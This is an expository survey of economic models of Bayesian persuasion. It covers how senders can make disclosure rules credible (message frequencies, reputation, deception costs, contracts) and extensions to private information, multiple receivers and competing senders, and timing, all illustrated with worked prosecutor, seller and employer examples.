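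The prosecutor loses nothing under this arrangement. Suppose he has announced that 60 percent of his investigations implicate the defendant. The only change he can make in secret is to implicate more innocent defendants and fewer guilty ones, which leaves the number of convictions the same. Lin and Liu show that every rule the receiver is willing to follow is credible if the sender's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the state and another that depends on the action. This includes every sender whose preferences don't depend on the state.

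Lin and Liu's used-car dealer cannot make his rule binding by showing buyers only the share of cars that pass. Suppose he has 100 cars, 30 of them good, and a buyer wants a car that is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. With full commitment, he would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones, sell all 60 and earn 120. But if buyers see only that 60 percent of cars pass, he can pass 60 bad cars instead, keep the good ones and earn 150.

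At least half the cars behind any message that leads to sales must be good, so some other message must cover mostly bad cars and lead to no sales. The dealer gains by swapping good cars from the first message for bad cars from the second. Buyers foresee this, so no informative rule is credible, and the dealer sells nothing and is left with good cars worth 30. Lin and Liu find the same breakdown when buyers compete on price. A seller who would reveal everything under full commitment cannot credibly disclose anything that raises his profit.

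The general test also covers longer chains of swaps. Take any list of state-action pairs (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ) that the rule produces, and move each state to the action of the next pair, with the last state taking a₁. The rule is credible if and only if no such move raises the sender's total payoff:

Σ v(aᵢ, ωᵢ) ≥ Σ v(aᵢ₊₁, ωᵢ), where aₙ₊₁ = a₁.

Checking these cycles is enough because any reshuffling of states among messages can be broken down into cycles. The dealer's rule fails this check because selling a good car and keeping a bad one gives him 2 + 0 = 2, while keeping the good car and selling the bad one gives him 1 + 2 = 3.

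Suppose a school gains 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. Its best scheme gives an A to every strong student and to three in seven weak ones. Moving an A from a strong student to a weak one would lower its payoff by 1, so a mandated grade distribution fully substitutes for commitment. As long as the number of As is fixed, nobody has to check who deserves one. The same policy does nothing for a school that would rather place its weak students, perhaps because the strong ones find jobs without help.

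Kamenica and Lin treat a cap on the average grade as another way of committing, but it restricts a school less than a fixed distribution does. With two grades, the cap limits the share of As, but with three, a school can replace two Bs with an A and a C without changing the average.

Fixed frequencies also work less well in small groups. Suppose a class has ten students, each of whom is strong with probability 0.3, and the school must give six As. On average 2.99 of the six go to strong students, which is just under half, so employers reject everyone with an A. With five As, an average of 59 percent go to strong students, and employers hire everyone with an A. The school therefore places 50 percent of the class, compared with 60 percent in a very large one. Lin and Liu prove that this kind of shortfall disappears as the group grows.

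If the receiver has more than two actions, observing message frequencies may not be enough to make a rule binding, even when both parties gain more from high actions in good states. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the sender's best rule leaves the receiver unsure of the state after either of its two messages, so the sender could match the good state with the higher action more often without changing the frequencies. No credible rule gives him more than 0.8, which he gets by saying nothing, while full commitment would give him 0.84. With two actions, parties with such preferences lose nothing compared with full commitment.

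In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers made American brokerages disclose the distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent to 51 percent almost at once and to 42 percent by the following year, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to them. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, argue that these changes broadly fit their theory of repeated communication, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other events in those years.

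Best and Quigley also point out that quotas can fail when the sender is impatient. An impatient seller with a fixed number of "buy" messages would use them all on his first customers, whatever the quality of the goods, and customers who expected this would ignore him. The prosecutor has the same problem if he wants his convictions early, even though he doesn't care whom he convicts. The problem is milder with patient players, and *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* derives Lin and Liu's partial commitment from repeated play.

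### Customers who remember

Best and Quigley's main model has one seller and a long line of customers, each of whom decides once whether to buy and then posts a review that reveals the product's quality. Later customers can see every past message and review. One product in three is good, and a customer buys if the probability that the product is good is at least one half. Each sale is worth 1 to the seller. With full commitment, he would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and sell two-thirds of the time. Without commitment, he would sell nothing if he dealt with only one customer.

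A patient seller can stay honest because customers will ignore him for a while if a review exposes a lie, and he would lose at least as much from the missed sales as he gained from the lie. He sells one-third of the time, and customers never have to punish him because he never lies.

Lying half the time is harder to sustain. A seller with a bad product will sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth only if both earn him the same, so each lie must lose him a full sale's worth of future business. Those losses cancel his gains from lying, so he does no better than an honest seller.

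More generally, a very patient sender's best payoff is the maximum, over Bayes-plausible distributions of posteriors, of

Σ μ₀(ω) × (the lowest payoff among the messages he sends in state ω).

Under full commitment, the average payoff of those messages takes the place of the lowest. In one-off cheap talk, the lowest payoff among all his messages counts in every state. Applied to three earlier examples, these formulas give:

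| Sender | One-off cheap talk | Repeated dealings | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Think tank with two reforms | 1 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Project with five possible qualities | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Best and Quigley prove that, when customers learn the truth about every past product, a patient sender gets the full persuasion payoff if and only if his best rule is partitional, meaning that it never randomises. Kamenica and Lin cite a further result by Best and Quigley for senders with state-independent preferences whose receivers have finitely many actions. For almost every prior, such a sender either gets his favourite action without disclosing anything or strictly gains from randomising. In these settings, a sender who would not get his favourite action without disclosure can therefore almost never get the full payoff by relying on customers' knowledge of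 past products.

Inaccurate reviews reduce the payoff further. If a review is right with probability p, a bad review must cost the seller 1/p in future sales for a lie to cost him 1 on average. But an honest seller of a good product also gets a bad review with probability 1 − p, and he loses the same amount. His average payoff falls from 1/3 to (2p − 1)/(3p), which is 0.30 if 90 percent of reviews are right and 0.11 if 60 percent are.

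One of the two remedies Best and Quigley propose uses a coin and a cup. The seller shakes the coin under the cup, looks at it, and recommends a bad product only if the coin shows heads. After deciding whether to buy, the customer lifts the cup and posts the result of the toss with her review. The seller's rule looks random to her when she decides, but afterwards anyone can check that he followed it, so customers need not punish him for lying when the coin showed heads. If reviews are accurate, a patient seller gets his full two-thirds. If they are not, the coin still helps, but customers sometimes punish an honest seller by mistake.

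The other remedy is an aggregator that shows customers only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long run of sales, after which the aggregator counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed period and customers ignore the seller. Errors in individual reviews largely average out over a long run, so a seller who closely follows his rule rarely gets a bad rating. This brings his payoff as close as he likes to the full persuasion payoff.

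The aggregator works because it hides information from customers. A seller who has had few bad reviews and is near the end of a run can safely lie every time, and a customer who knew this would ignore him. Since she doesn't know how far the run has progressed, she can only respond to his average conduct. In the published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley extend the result to every communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk. The scheme still requires trust that the aggregator will apply its own rule, so they suggest that it publish the full history at the end of each run.

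### A reputation for partial honesty

In Best and Quigley's model, customers are sure that they are dealing with an ordinary profit-seeker. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the receivers think the sender may instead be a "behavioural type", who always reports the favourable state truthfully and lies with a fixed probability π in the unfavourable one. The sender's reputation is the probability the receivers assign to his being this type, which they revise after each round, when they learn the state. Mathevet and colleagues have in mind institutions such as the Federal Reserve, whose chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress in 1987 that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence".

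Suppose that the prior probability of the favourable state is 0.3 and the receivers act as the sender wishes when they think it at least 50 percent likely. The ideal π is then 3/7, which lets the sender succeed 60 percent of the time, the most he can ever achieve. If the behavioural type lies slightly less often, with probability 0.4, a sender known to be that type would succeed 58 percent of the time. Mathevet and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Fudenberg and Levine to show that a sufficiently patient sender succeeds at least about 58 percent of the time in every equilibrium, even if the receivers initially think he is unlikely to be the behavioural type.

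This sender must also be indifferent between lying and honesty whenever he mixes the two, but he avoids the losses of Best and Quigley's seller. Honesty raises his reputation and a lie lowers it, so higher future payoffs can make up for the sale he forgoes by being honest, and communication need not break down. In the computed equilibria, a sender with a better reputation is nearly always more likely to lie. If his reputation is high enough, he lies every time the state is unfavourable, and the receivers still believe him. With π at 0.4, this can happen only when they are at least 95 percent sure that he is the behavioural type.

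Mathevet and colleagues find that, for any fixed level of patience, it is not best for the sender to imitate a type who lies as often as the ideal rule does. If the type is too close to the ideal, the sender does no better than he would with no reputation to build, unless his reputation is already extremely high. This is probably because the receivers' trust then leaves him no room to lie more often than the type, so his conduct hardly differs from the type's and honesty barely improves his reputation.

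An earlier theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson implies that the sender eventually loses his reputation. For a patient sender, the loss comes so late that it hardly affects his total payoff.

### Costs of deceiving

Some senders keep to their rule because they dislike deceiving people. In Eilat and Neeman (2023), *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, a sender who departs from the message his rule prescribes suffers a penalty proportional to the distance between the belief he creates and the belief he should have created, so there is no penalty for a lie that nobody believes.

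Suppose that a prosecutor who lies incurs a penalty of c times the resulting change in the judge's probability of guilt, and that a conviction is worth 1 to him. Under his best rule, saying "guilty" when he should say "innocent" raises her probability from 0 to 0.5. The lie gains him 1 and carries a penalty of 0.5c, so he follows the rule only if c is at least 2. If c is between 1 and 2, he can use stronger evidence, so that "guilty" raises her probability to 1/c and the penalty for lying equals the gain. If c is below 1, he gains by lying even under full disclosure, and for him to be believed, an indifferent judge must convict only some of the time.

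| Deception cost c | Judge's probability of guilt after "guilty" | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (she convicts one time in four) | 15% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 45% | 85% |
| 2 or more | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |

The sender's payoff is given by a concave envelope whose slope cannot exceed c, the cost of deception. Eilat and Neeman show that lowering this cost always hurts the sender but may help or hurt the receiver. The prosecutor's payoff rises smoothly with c, whereas with fixed credibility it drops abruptly at a single point. For Crawford and Sobel's biased expert, raising the cost of deception has the same effect as reducing his bias.

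Eilat and Neeman describe a model by Guo and Shmaya (2021) in which the sender announces a forecast, such as a 70 percent chance of success, and faces a larger penalty the further the forecast is from the truth. The sender gets the full persuasion payoff if this penalty is high enough, the receiver has two actions and the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. He gets this payoff under every pattern of play consistent with the players' reasoning about each other's rationality, so he doesn't need a favourable equilibrium.

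In Nguyen and Tan (2021), the sender can privately change the outcome of a test he has announced, at a cost that depends on the outcome. He benefits from attaching the belief he most wants the receiver to hold to the outcome that is hardest to fake. For example, a prosecutor will never forge a DNA match if doing so costs him more than a conviction is worth to him.

All these costs have to rise with the stakes. If a conviction were worth 10 to the prosecutor instead of 1, Eilat and Neeman's c would have to be 20 to preserve his best rule.

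### Enforceable payments

A contract can substitute for the sender's honesty if a court can verify the state afterwards. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, the sender promises, before the state is realised, to make payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. He may pay the receiver, as a shopkeeper does with a refund, or "burn" money by paying an outsider.

If the prosecutor promises to forfeit more than a conviction is worth to him whenever the judge convicts an innocent defendant, he reports truthfully, gets 30 percent of defendants convicted, and never has to pay. This contract cannot give him the benefit of a 60 percent conviction rate. He would implicate exactly three in seven innocent defendants only if he were indifferent between lying and honesty, which requires a fine equal to the value of a conviction. That fine would cancel his gain from convicting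 innocent defendants, just as lost sales cancel the gains of Best and Quigley's seller.

A private lottery over contracts solves the problem. The prosecutor draws the contract with the fine with probability 4/7 and a contract with no payments with probability 3/7. He sees the result, but the judge knows only the odds. He calls only guilty defendants guilty if he draws the fine, and calls every defendant guilty if he doesn't. An innocent defendant is therefore called guilty with probability 3/7, and the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants. The prosecutor never pays the fine. The result must stay private because a judge who saw that there was no fine would ignore him. The paper proves that private lotteries over burning contracts give the sender exactly the persuasion payoff in every finite game.

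A sender who can also pay the receiver may do better than one who can only persuade. Suppose that 30 percent of products are good, that a buyer gains 1 from a good one and loses 1 from a bad one, and that a sale is worth 2 to the seller. With persuasion alone, the seller makes a sale 60 percent of the time and earns 1.2 on average. If he instead pays every buyer 0.4, they all buy and he keeps 1.6.

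The results assume that the sender gets his favourite equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, the most he can guarantee himself is the highest total payoff that any single action gives the two parties, minus what the receiver would get with no information. If a sale is worth 1 to the seller and a buyer loses 9 from a bad product instead of 1, this guarantee is zero, whereas a favourable equilibrium gives him one third. Contracts can also reduce the parties' total payoff when both make promises at the same time. In one of the paper's examples, the total is 6 in every equilibrium without payments, but simultaneous promises create an equilibrium in which it is 5.

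### How the substitutes compare

The last column gives the prosecutor's conviction rate when the prior probability of guilt is 30 percent and the judge's threshold for convicting is one half.

| Substitute | What the receiver must observe | Is the full persuasion payoff reachable? | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test with verifiable results | The test ordered and any result the sender shows | Yes, if he cannot add private tests | 60% |
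| Private tests, shown selectively | The design and result of each test shown | Yes with state-independent preferences, if he can always run a test and would not gain by proving the state | 60% |
| Proof of facts already known | The proof | Only if a best rule is partitional and he would not gain by proving the state | 30% |
| Published message frequencies | The share of each message over many cases | Yes, if no swap of states between messages pays | 60% |
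| Repeated dealings with a full record | Past messages and states | Only if the best rule is partitional | 30% |
| Repeated dealings with a coin and cup | Past messages, states and coin tosses | Yes, if reviews are accurate and he is patient | 60% |
| Repeated dealings with an aggregator | The current rating | Almost, if he is patient | Close to 60% |
| Reputation for partial honesty | Past messages and states | Almost, if he is patient and may be a suitable type | Close to 60% |
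| Costs of deceiving | The message, with the size of the cost known | Yes, if the cost is high enough for the stakes | 60% if c is at least 2 |
| Private lottery over contracts | The odds of each contract | Yes, if a court can verify the state and the equilibrium is favourable | 60% |

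## Adjusting the rule for private information, several parties and time

A sender who can commit to a disclosure rule still has to choose the right one. The basic model makes this easier than usual by assuming that he knows what the receiver believes and wants, that she hears from nobody else, and that she decides only once. Relaxing some of these assumptions only changes the graph whose envelope he has to draw, while relaxing others requires a different method.

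### What the receiver already knows

Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know which judge will hear his case. Half of the judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the other half only when it is at least 0.8. A posterior from 0.5 up to 0.8 gives him a 50 percent chance of conviction, and a posterior of 0.8 or more makes conviction certain. He draws the envelope of this averaged function as before. At the prior of 0.3, the highest line joins the posteriors 0 and 0.8, and he wins 37.5 percent of cases. If he aimed for a posterior of 0.5, he would win 60 percent of cases before lenient judges and none before strict ones, or 30 percent overall. Kamenica notes that a sender can average over a receiver's private information in this way whether it concerns her preferences or the state.

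The prosecutor would gain from knowing which judge he faces, but not from asking her. Suppose he asks whether she is strict or lenient and promises the investigation that would be best for him if her answer were true. A lenient judge would claim to be strict, because the investigation for strict judges leads her to the right verdict 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the one designed for her. To get an honest answer, he would have to offer her an equally accurate investigation, which would produce a conviction at most 37.5 percent of the time. Kolotilin, Mylovanov, Zapechelnyuk and Li proved in 2017 that, under certain conditions, a sender never gains by asking a receiver about her preferences. Asking can help when the receiver knows something about the state. Kamenica cites a 2017 result by Li and Shi, in which a seller does better by giving buyers different information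 according to what they report than by telling every buyer everything.

A receiver's own information about the state limits what the sender can achieve. Bergemann and Morris return to the depositor who gets 0.9 from staying with a solvent bank and −1 from staying with an insolvent one, where the two are equally likely. She now has a tip about the bank. If the tip is right 70 percent of the time, their conditions give the following results for a regulator who wants as few runs as possible:

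| Depositor's information | Runs on insolvent banks | Runs on solvent banks |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 10% | 0% |
| A tip that the regulator can see | 43% | 0% |
| A tip that the regulator cannot see | 61% | 0% |

A depositor with a good tip stays without encouragement. One with a bad tip needs strong reassurance, which the regulator can give to only 39 percent of insolvent banks before it stops working. If he sees the tips, he reveals that the other 61 percent are insolvent only to depositors with bad tips. If he doesn't, he reveals it to everyone, and depositors with good tips withdraw too. Bergemann and Morris find that asking depositors for their tips doesn't help the regulator in this example either.

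The receiver might also be able to investigate after hearing the message. Suppose the judge can learn the truth at a cost of 0.2. She will investigate if her chance of making a mistake otherwise is above 0.2, so the prosecutor has to raise her belief in guilt to 0.8 before she will convict without checking. His conviction rate falls to 37.5 percent, and she is right 92.5 percent of the time without investigating. Kamenica reports a general result by Ludmila Matyskova that the sender can always restrict himself, without doing worse, to rules under which the receiver never investigates. The receiver's ability to investigate never helps the sender, but it may help or harm the receiver.

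### Starting from different beliefs

The sender and receiver may disagree before any evidence arrives. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study parties who know each other's priors and each think the other's is wrong. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit she expects the project to bring to her agency, and that benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2.

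| | Benefit 1 | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The politician benefits from what he regards as her excessive optimism. If he revealed everything, he would expect her average effort to fall from 1.7 to 1.1. He does better than he would by staying silent if he runs a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she knows the benefit is 1 or 2, thinks 2 is five times as likely, and raises her effort to 1.83. He gives this second result a probability of 0.9 and so expects an average effort of 1.8, while she gives it a probability of only 0.6 and expects the average to stay at 1.7.

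The drawing method still works when the parties' priors differ, because a fixed formula converts one party's posterior into the other's under any disclosure rule. Let r(ω) be the sender's prior probability of state ω divided by the receiver's. If a message gives the receiver the posterior μ, the sender considers that message Σ μ(ω) r(ω) times as likely as she does. He multiplies his value at each of her posteriors by this factor and draws the envelope of the result. The politician's function is then the product of the bureaucrat's expectations of the benefit and of r, the same form of payoff as in Rayo and Segal's model. He wants her to work hard after messages that he considers more likely than she does. The worst state is the only one he considers more likely than she does, so he pools it with the best.

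With only two possible benefits, a politician who is more pessimistic than the bureaucrat says nothing, and one who is more optimistic reveals everything. With three or more, Alonso and Câmara prove that the politician gains from disclosure for almost every pair of priors, provided that the bureaucrat's action equals the benefit she expects and his payoff varies smoothly with her action and always responds to it. This gain is calculated from the politician's own prior, though, so if that prior is badly wrong, he will also be wrong about how often the study encourages the bureaucrat.

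### Preparing for the worst

To average over what the receiver might know, the sender must assign probabilities to it. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best*, consider a sender who has a best guess about what else the receiver may learn but doesn't fully trust that guess. He first keeps only the rules that do best in the worst case, when any further news is as damaging to him as possible. Among those, he chooses the one that would be best if his guess were right.

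The prosecutor's usual rule leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5 after "guilty". In the worst case, another test then moves it to just below 0.5 almost every time, and he gets almost no convictions. If he raises her belief to 0.9 instead, he gets a conviction rate of 33.3 percent when no other news arrives. But further news could move her either to certainty of guilt or to just below 0.5, which would cut the rate to 26.7 percent. Full disclosure guarantees him 30 percent, because no news can change the mind of a judge who knows the truth. No other rule guarantees as much, so he reveals everything.

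Other senders may still withhold information. Hostile news could always reveal the state, so no rule can guarantee more than full disclosure does. A rule that pools some states matches this guarantee only if, at every belief about those states, the sender gets at least what he would get on average from revealing them. The lobbyist whose payoff was concave meets this condition, so he can still commission no study.

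Kosterina's 2018 model applies worst-case reasoning to a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior. According to Kamenica, a receiver in this model who takes the action the sender dislikes is still uncertain of the state, unlike the judge in the basic courtroom example, who is certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits.

### When the receiver misreads the evidence

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the drawing method to receivers who make systematic mistakes in updating. The method works whenever the receiver's mistaken posterior depends only on the correct one and the prior. The sender works out how the receiver would act at each correct posterior, given her mistake, and draws the envelope of his resulting payoff.

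Suppose the judge pays too little attention to how rare guilt is. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of guilt, here 3 to 7 or 0.43, by how many times as likely the message is for the guilty as for the innocent. If she uses the square root of the prior odds, 0.65, she convicts on any message that is at least 1.53 times as likely for the guilty as for the innocent. The correct posterior probability of guilt after such a message can be as low as 0.40. The prosecutor can therefore implicate every guilty defendant and 65 percent of the innocent, and the judge convicts 76 percent of all defendants.

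The judge's verdicts are now right only 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she acquitted everyone. A receiver who updates correctly does at least as well on average with disclosure as without it, but this judge does worse. Other mistakes hurt the sender. If the judge moved only 80 percent of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he would have to raise the correct posterior to 0.55 to get a conviction, and his conviction rate would fall to 54.5 percent.

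The method can fail if the receiver's mistake depends on how the information is packaged. Kamenica describes a model by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin in which a reader treats related news reports as if they were independent. Someone who owns several news outlets can then shift the reader's beliefs in ways that Bayes plausibility rules out.

### Several receivers

Kamenica identifies two cases in which the problem is no harder with several receivers than with one. In the first, all messages are public, so the receivers share a posterior, and the sender takes the concave envelope of his payoff from their joint response to it. In the second, the sender can send private messages, each receiver cares only about her own action, and his payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each receiver. He can then solve a separate problem for each one.

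Suppose instead that three judges hear the case and two votes are enough to convict. Each judge gets 1 for voting correctly and 0 otherwise, so she votes to convict if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff is no longer a sum across judges, because a third vote adds nothing once he has two. With public messages, all three judges vote alike and he wins 60 percent of cases.

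Private messages let him avoid wasting votes on innocent defendants:

- If the defendant is guilty, he recommends conviction to all three judges.
- If the defendant is innocent, then with probability 9/14 he recommends conviction to two judges chosen at random and acquittal to the third. Otherwise he recommends acquittal to all three.

Each judge hears "convict" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones (9/14 × 2/3), so her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and she votes to convict. The panel convicts 75 percent of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14). If one vote were enough, the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted. If the vote had to be unanimous, private messages wouldn't help him more than public ones.

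The rule works only if each judge cares about her own vote, not the verdict. If she cared about the verdict, she would realise that her vote changes it only when exactly one other judge has voted to convict, which happens only if the defendant is innocent, so she would vote to acquit whatever the prosecutor recommended.

Bergemann and Morris have a general method for such problems. The sender's rule recommends an action to each receiver, with probabilities that depend on the state. The rule is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if every receiver wants to follow her recommendation when she expects the others to follow theirs. They prove that a sender can reach an outcome by disclosure if and only if it is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. As with one receiver, he can find the best outcome by linear programming. If there is only one possible state, the definition reduces to the correlated equilibrium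 that Aumann introduced in 1974.

An economist can also use this set when there is no sender, which Bergemann and Morris call the metaphorical use of information design. The set contains every outcome that could arise from additional information the players might have, so it shows what one can predict about a game without knowing what that information is. Giving the players more information at the start can only shrink the set.

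Whether to communicate publicly or privately depends on how the receivers affect one another. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants two firms to invest as often as possible, and good and bad states are equally likely. A firm that invests gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and it loses a further 0.1 if the other firm also invests. The government should always recommend investment to both firms in the good state. In the bad state, it should recommend investment to at most one firm, each with probability 40 percent. If it had to send both firms the same message, each would invest in the bad state only 36 percent of the time. If each investing firm instead gained 0.1 when the other also invested, a shared message would be best, and both would invest in the bad state 67 percent of the time.

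These results assume that receivers play the equilibrium the sender prefers, an assumption that matters more when there are several receivers. Suppose the prosecutor tells three judges who care about the verdict to convict every defendant. If all three comply, no single vote can change the verdict, so none of them gains by disobeying. For the same reason, all voting to acquit is also an equilibrium. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva's method also works for a sender who fears that receivers will play an equilibrium he doesn't want. According to Kamenica, the sender first finds the best private messages for every prior the receivers might share. He then draws the envelope of the resulting payoffs to find the best public message to send before the private ones.

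### Prosecutor against defence

A rival sender can add to what the prosecutor discloses but cannot remove any of it. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies senders who choose their rules simultaneously. Each can use any rule and can correlate his messages with the others' in any way. A Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors is then an equilibrium outcome if and only if no sender would want to add information at any of those posteriors. Graphically, every sender's value function must touch its concave envelope at each of those posteriors.

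Let a defence lawyer get 1 from an acquittal and 0 from a conviction. Her value function is 1 when the judge's probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 0 from there on. Its envelope is flat at 1 up to 0.5 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at certainty of guilt. Comparing both value functions with their envelopes gives:

| Judge's probability of guilt | Does the prosecutor want to add information? | Does the defence? |
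|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No |

The judge ends up certain of the truth and so convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. If the prosecutor used his old rule, the defence could respond to the belief of 0.5 with a test that lowered it to 0.49 about 98 percent of the time and proved guilt the rest of the time. This response has the same effect as the news in Dworczak and Pavan's worst case, and it forces the prosecutor to disclose just as much.

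Gentzkow and Kamenica show that opposed senders don't always reveal everything. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if two senders have exactly opposite payoffs and their value functions are nonlinear between every pair of states. In the courtroom example, an innocent defendant may have been at the scene or elsewhere. Neither lawyer cares which, so the judge may never find out.

Full disclosure is always an equilibrium when there are at least two senders, even if none of them wants it. Two prosecutors could both reveal everything, because neither can hide what the other shows. But the original 60 percent rule is also an equilibrium, and both prefer it. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that when two equilibria can be ranked by informativeness, every sender weakly prefers the less informative one, which is a reason to expect senders to choose it.

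### When competition reduces information

Competition can reduce how much of the truth comes out, contrary to a belief that underlies arguments for a free press and adversarial trials. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example. Two firms each sell a drug, and each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy it only if the probability that it works well is above 0.5. Each firm either reveals whether its own drug works well for each patient or reveals nothing.

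| Firm 1's share, firm 2's share | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each firm does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the firms colluded, both would reveal, because cautious patients buy only when they have good news. If each firm could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium even without collusion.

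Whether competition between senders can reduce disclosure depends on what each sender can do individually. Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David Blackwell, if each sender, whatever the others disclose, can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for competition never to make the outcome strictly less informative than collusion, whatever the senders want. The theorem covers only equilibria in which no sender randomises between rules. Competition may also produce different information rather than more, and a particular receiver could then be better off under collusion.

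Competition can lead senders to reveal a lot of information even when the condition fails. According to *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar senders who disclose only the quality of their own proposals reveal more as their number grows, and reveal everything in the limit. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a receiver chooses one sender to deal with. If the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences, the receiver captures all the surplus from their information in every equilibrium.

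When a buyer visits sellers one at a time, how much they disclose can depend on what they know about her. Kamenica describes a model by Board and Lu in which all sellers offer the same product and each decides what to tell her about it. If they can see what she already believes, for instance through browser cookies, and can match one another's messages, each discloses only as much as a monopolist would. If they can do neither, they reveal everything as the cost of visiting another seller approaches zero.

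Su and Subramanian (2022), in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, study two senders who each know only part of the state and speak in a fixed order. The order in which they commit to their disclosure rules can change both senders' payoffs. This happens when the two are willing to cooperate in some states and the second speaker, by committing first, can make a credible threat that limits the first speaker's choices.

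### When to release the news

Spreading messages over time does not help the sender if the state is fixed and nobody minds waiting, just as follow-up tests did not help the prosecutor. Timing matters if the state changes, if past actions limit present options, or if the parties disagree about when to act.

Ely's *Beeps* (2017) solves problems in which the state changes over time. In Kamenica's version of its main example, an employee starts unready for promotion and becomes ready at a random moment. She asks for promotion once she is confident enough that she is ready. The firm sees when she becomes ready and wants her to ask as late as possible. Suppose she becomes ready at a rate of 1 a year, so that it takes a year on average, and asks when the probability she assigns to being ready passes 1/2.

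| Firm's policy | Average time until she asks |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.69 years |
| Tell her as soon as she is ready | 1 year |
| Tell her 0.69 years after she becomes ready | 1.69 years |

If the firm says nothing, the probability that the employee is ready after t years is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which reaches 1/2 at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the delayed policy, an employee who has heard nothing knows only that she was not ready 0.69 years ago. The probability that she has become ready since then is exactly 1/2, so she keeps waiting. A longer delay would fail because she would ask before the news arrived.

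For any rate λ and threshold p, silence lasts −ln(1 − p)/λ and transparency lasts 1/λ on average. The best delayed policy lasts for the sum of the two, so it always does better than either.

Adding noise is less effective than adding delay. In Ely's original story, a worker stops to check her email when she thinks a message is probably waiting, and her employer decides when her computer beeps. If emails arrive at a rate of one an hour and the threshold is again 1/2, random beeps give at most 1.17 hours of work by Ely's formula. That maximum occurs when about four in five emails trigger a beep. A delayed beep gives 1.69 hours.

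The envelope is still part of the solution, but the function underneath it now includes the sender's own future. Let f(μ) be what the receiver's belief μ will become by the next period if she hears nothing, and let δ be the weight the sender puts on the future. His best payoff V is the concave envelope of

(1 − δ) v̂(μ) + δ V(f(μ)).

Since V appears on both sides, Ely starts with a guess, draws the envelope, puts the result back into the formula and repeats. He proves that this always converges to the right answer. In the employee example, the solution is to say nothing until her belief reaches the threshold, and then release just enough news to hold it there. The method assumes that the receiver acts on her current belief and never waits for better information.

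When receivers do look ahead, a sender can keep them waiting by promising information later. Suppose a client has two equally likely options, gains 1 from choosing the right one, and pays a consultant 0.05 a month until she decides. With no information, she would choose at once and expect 0.5. If the consultant commits to revealing the answer only after ten months, with no information before then, she is just willing to wait, because waiting also gives her 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. He can't keep her longer on average, since the information adds at most 0.5 to her payoff.

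The consultant would like to postpone the answer again when the ten months are up, so his promise has to bind him. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* compares a sender who can commit to all future tests with one who can commit only to the current test. With full commitment, the sender does best by revealing everything at once after a delay. A sender who can commit only to the current test releases information gradually if he is strongly biased towards waiting, but does as well as with full commitment if his bias is small.

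A sender may care about both what the receiver does and when she does it. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds a tension between these aims. Steering her towards a particular action usually requires specific, incomplete information, whereas keeping her waiting requires promising her enough information later. If the two parties disagree about when to abandon a risky project, Chen and Liu (2026) find that the best form of disclosure depends on the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, a standard measure of risk aversion.

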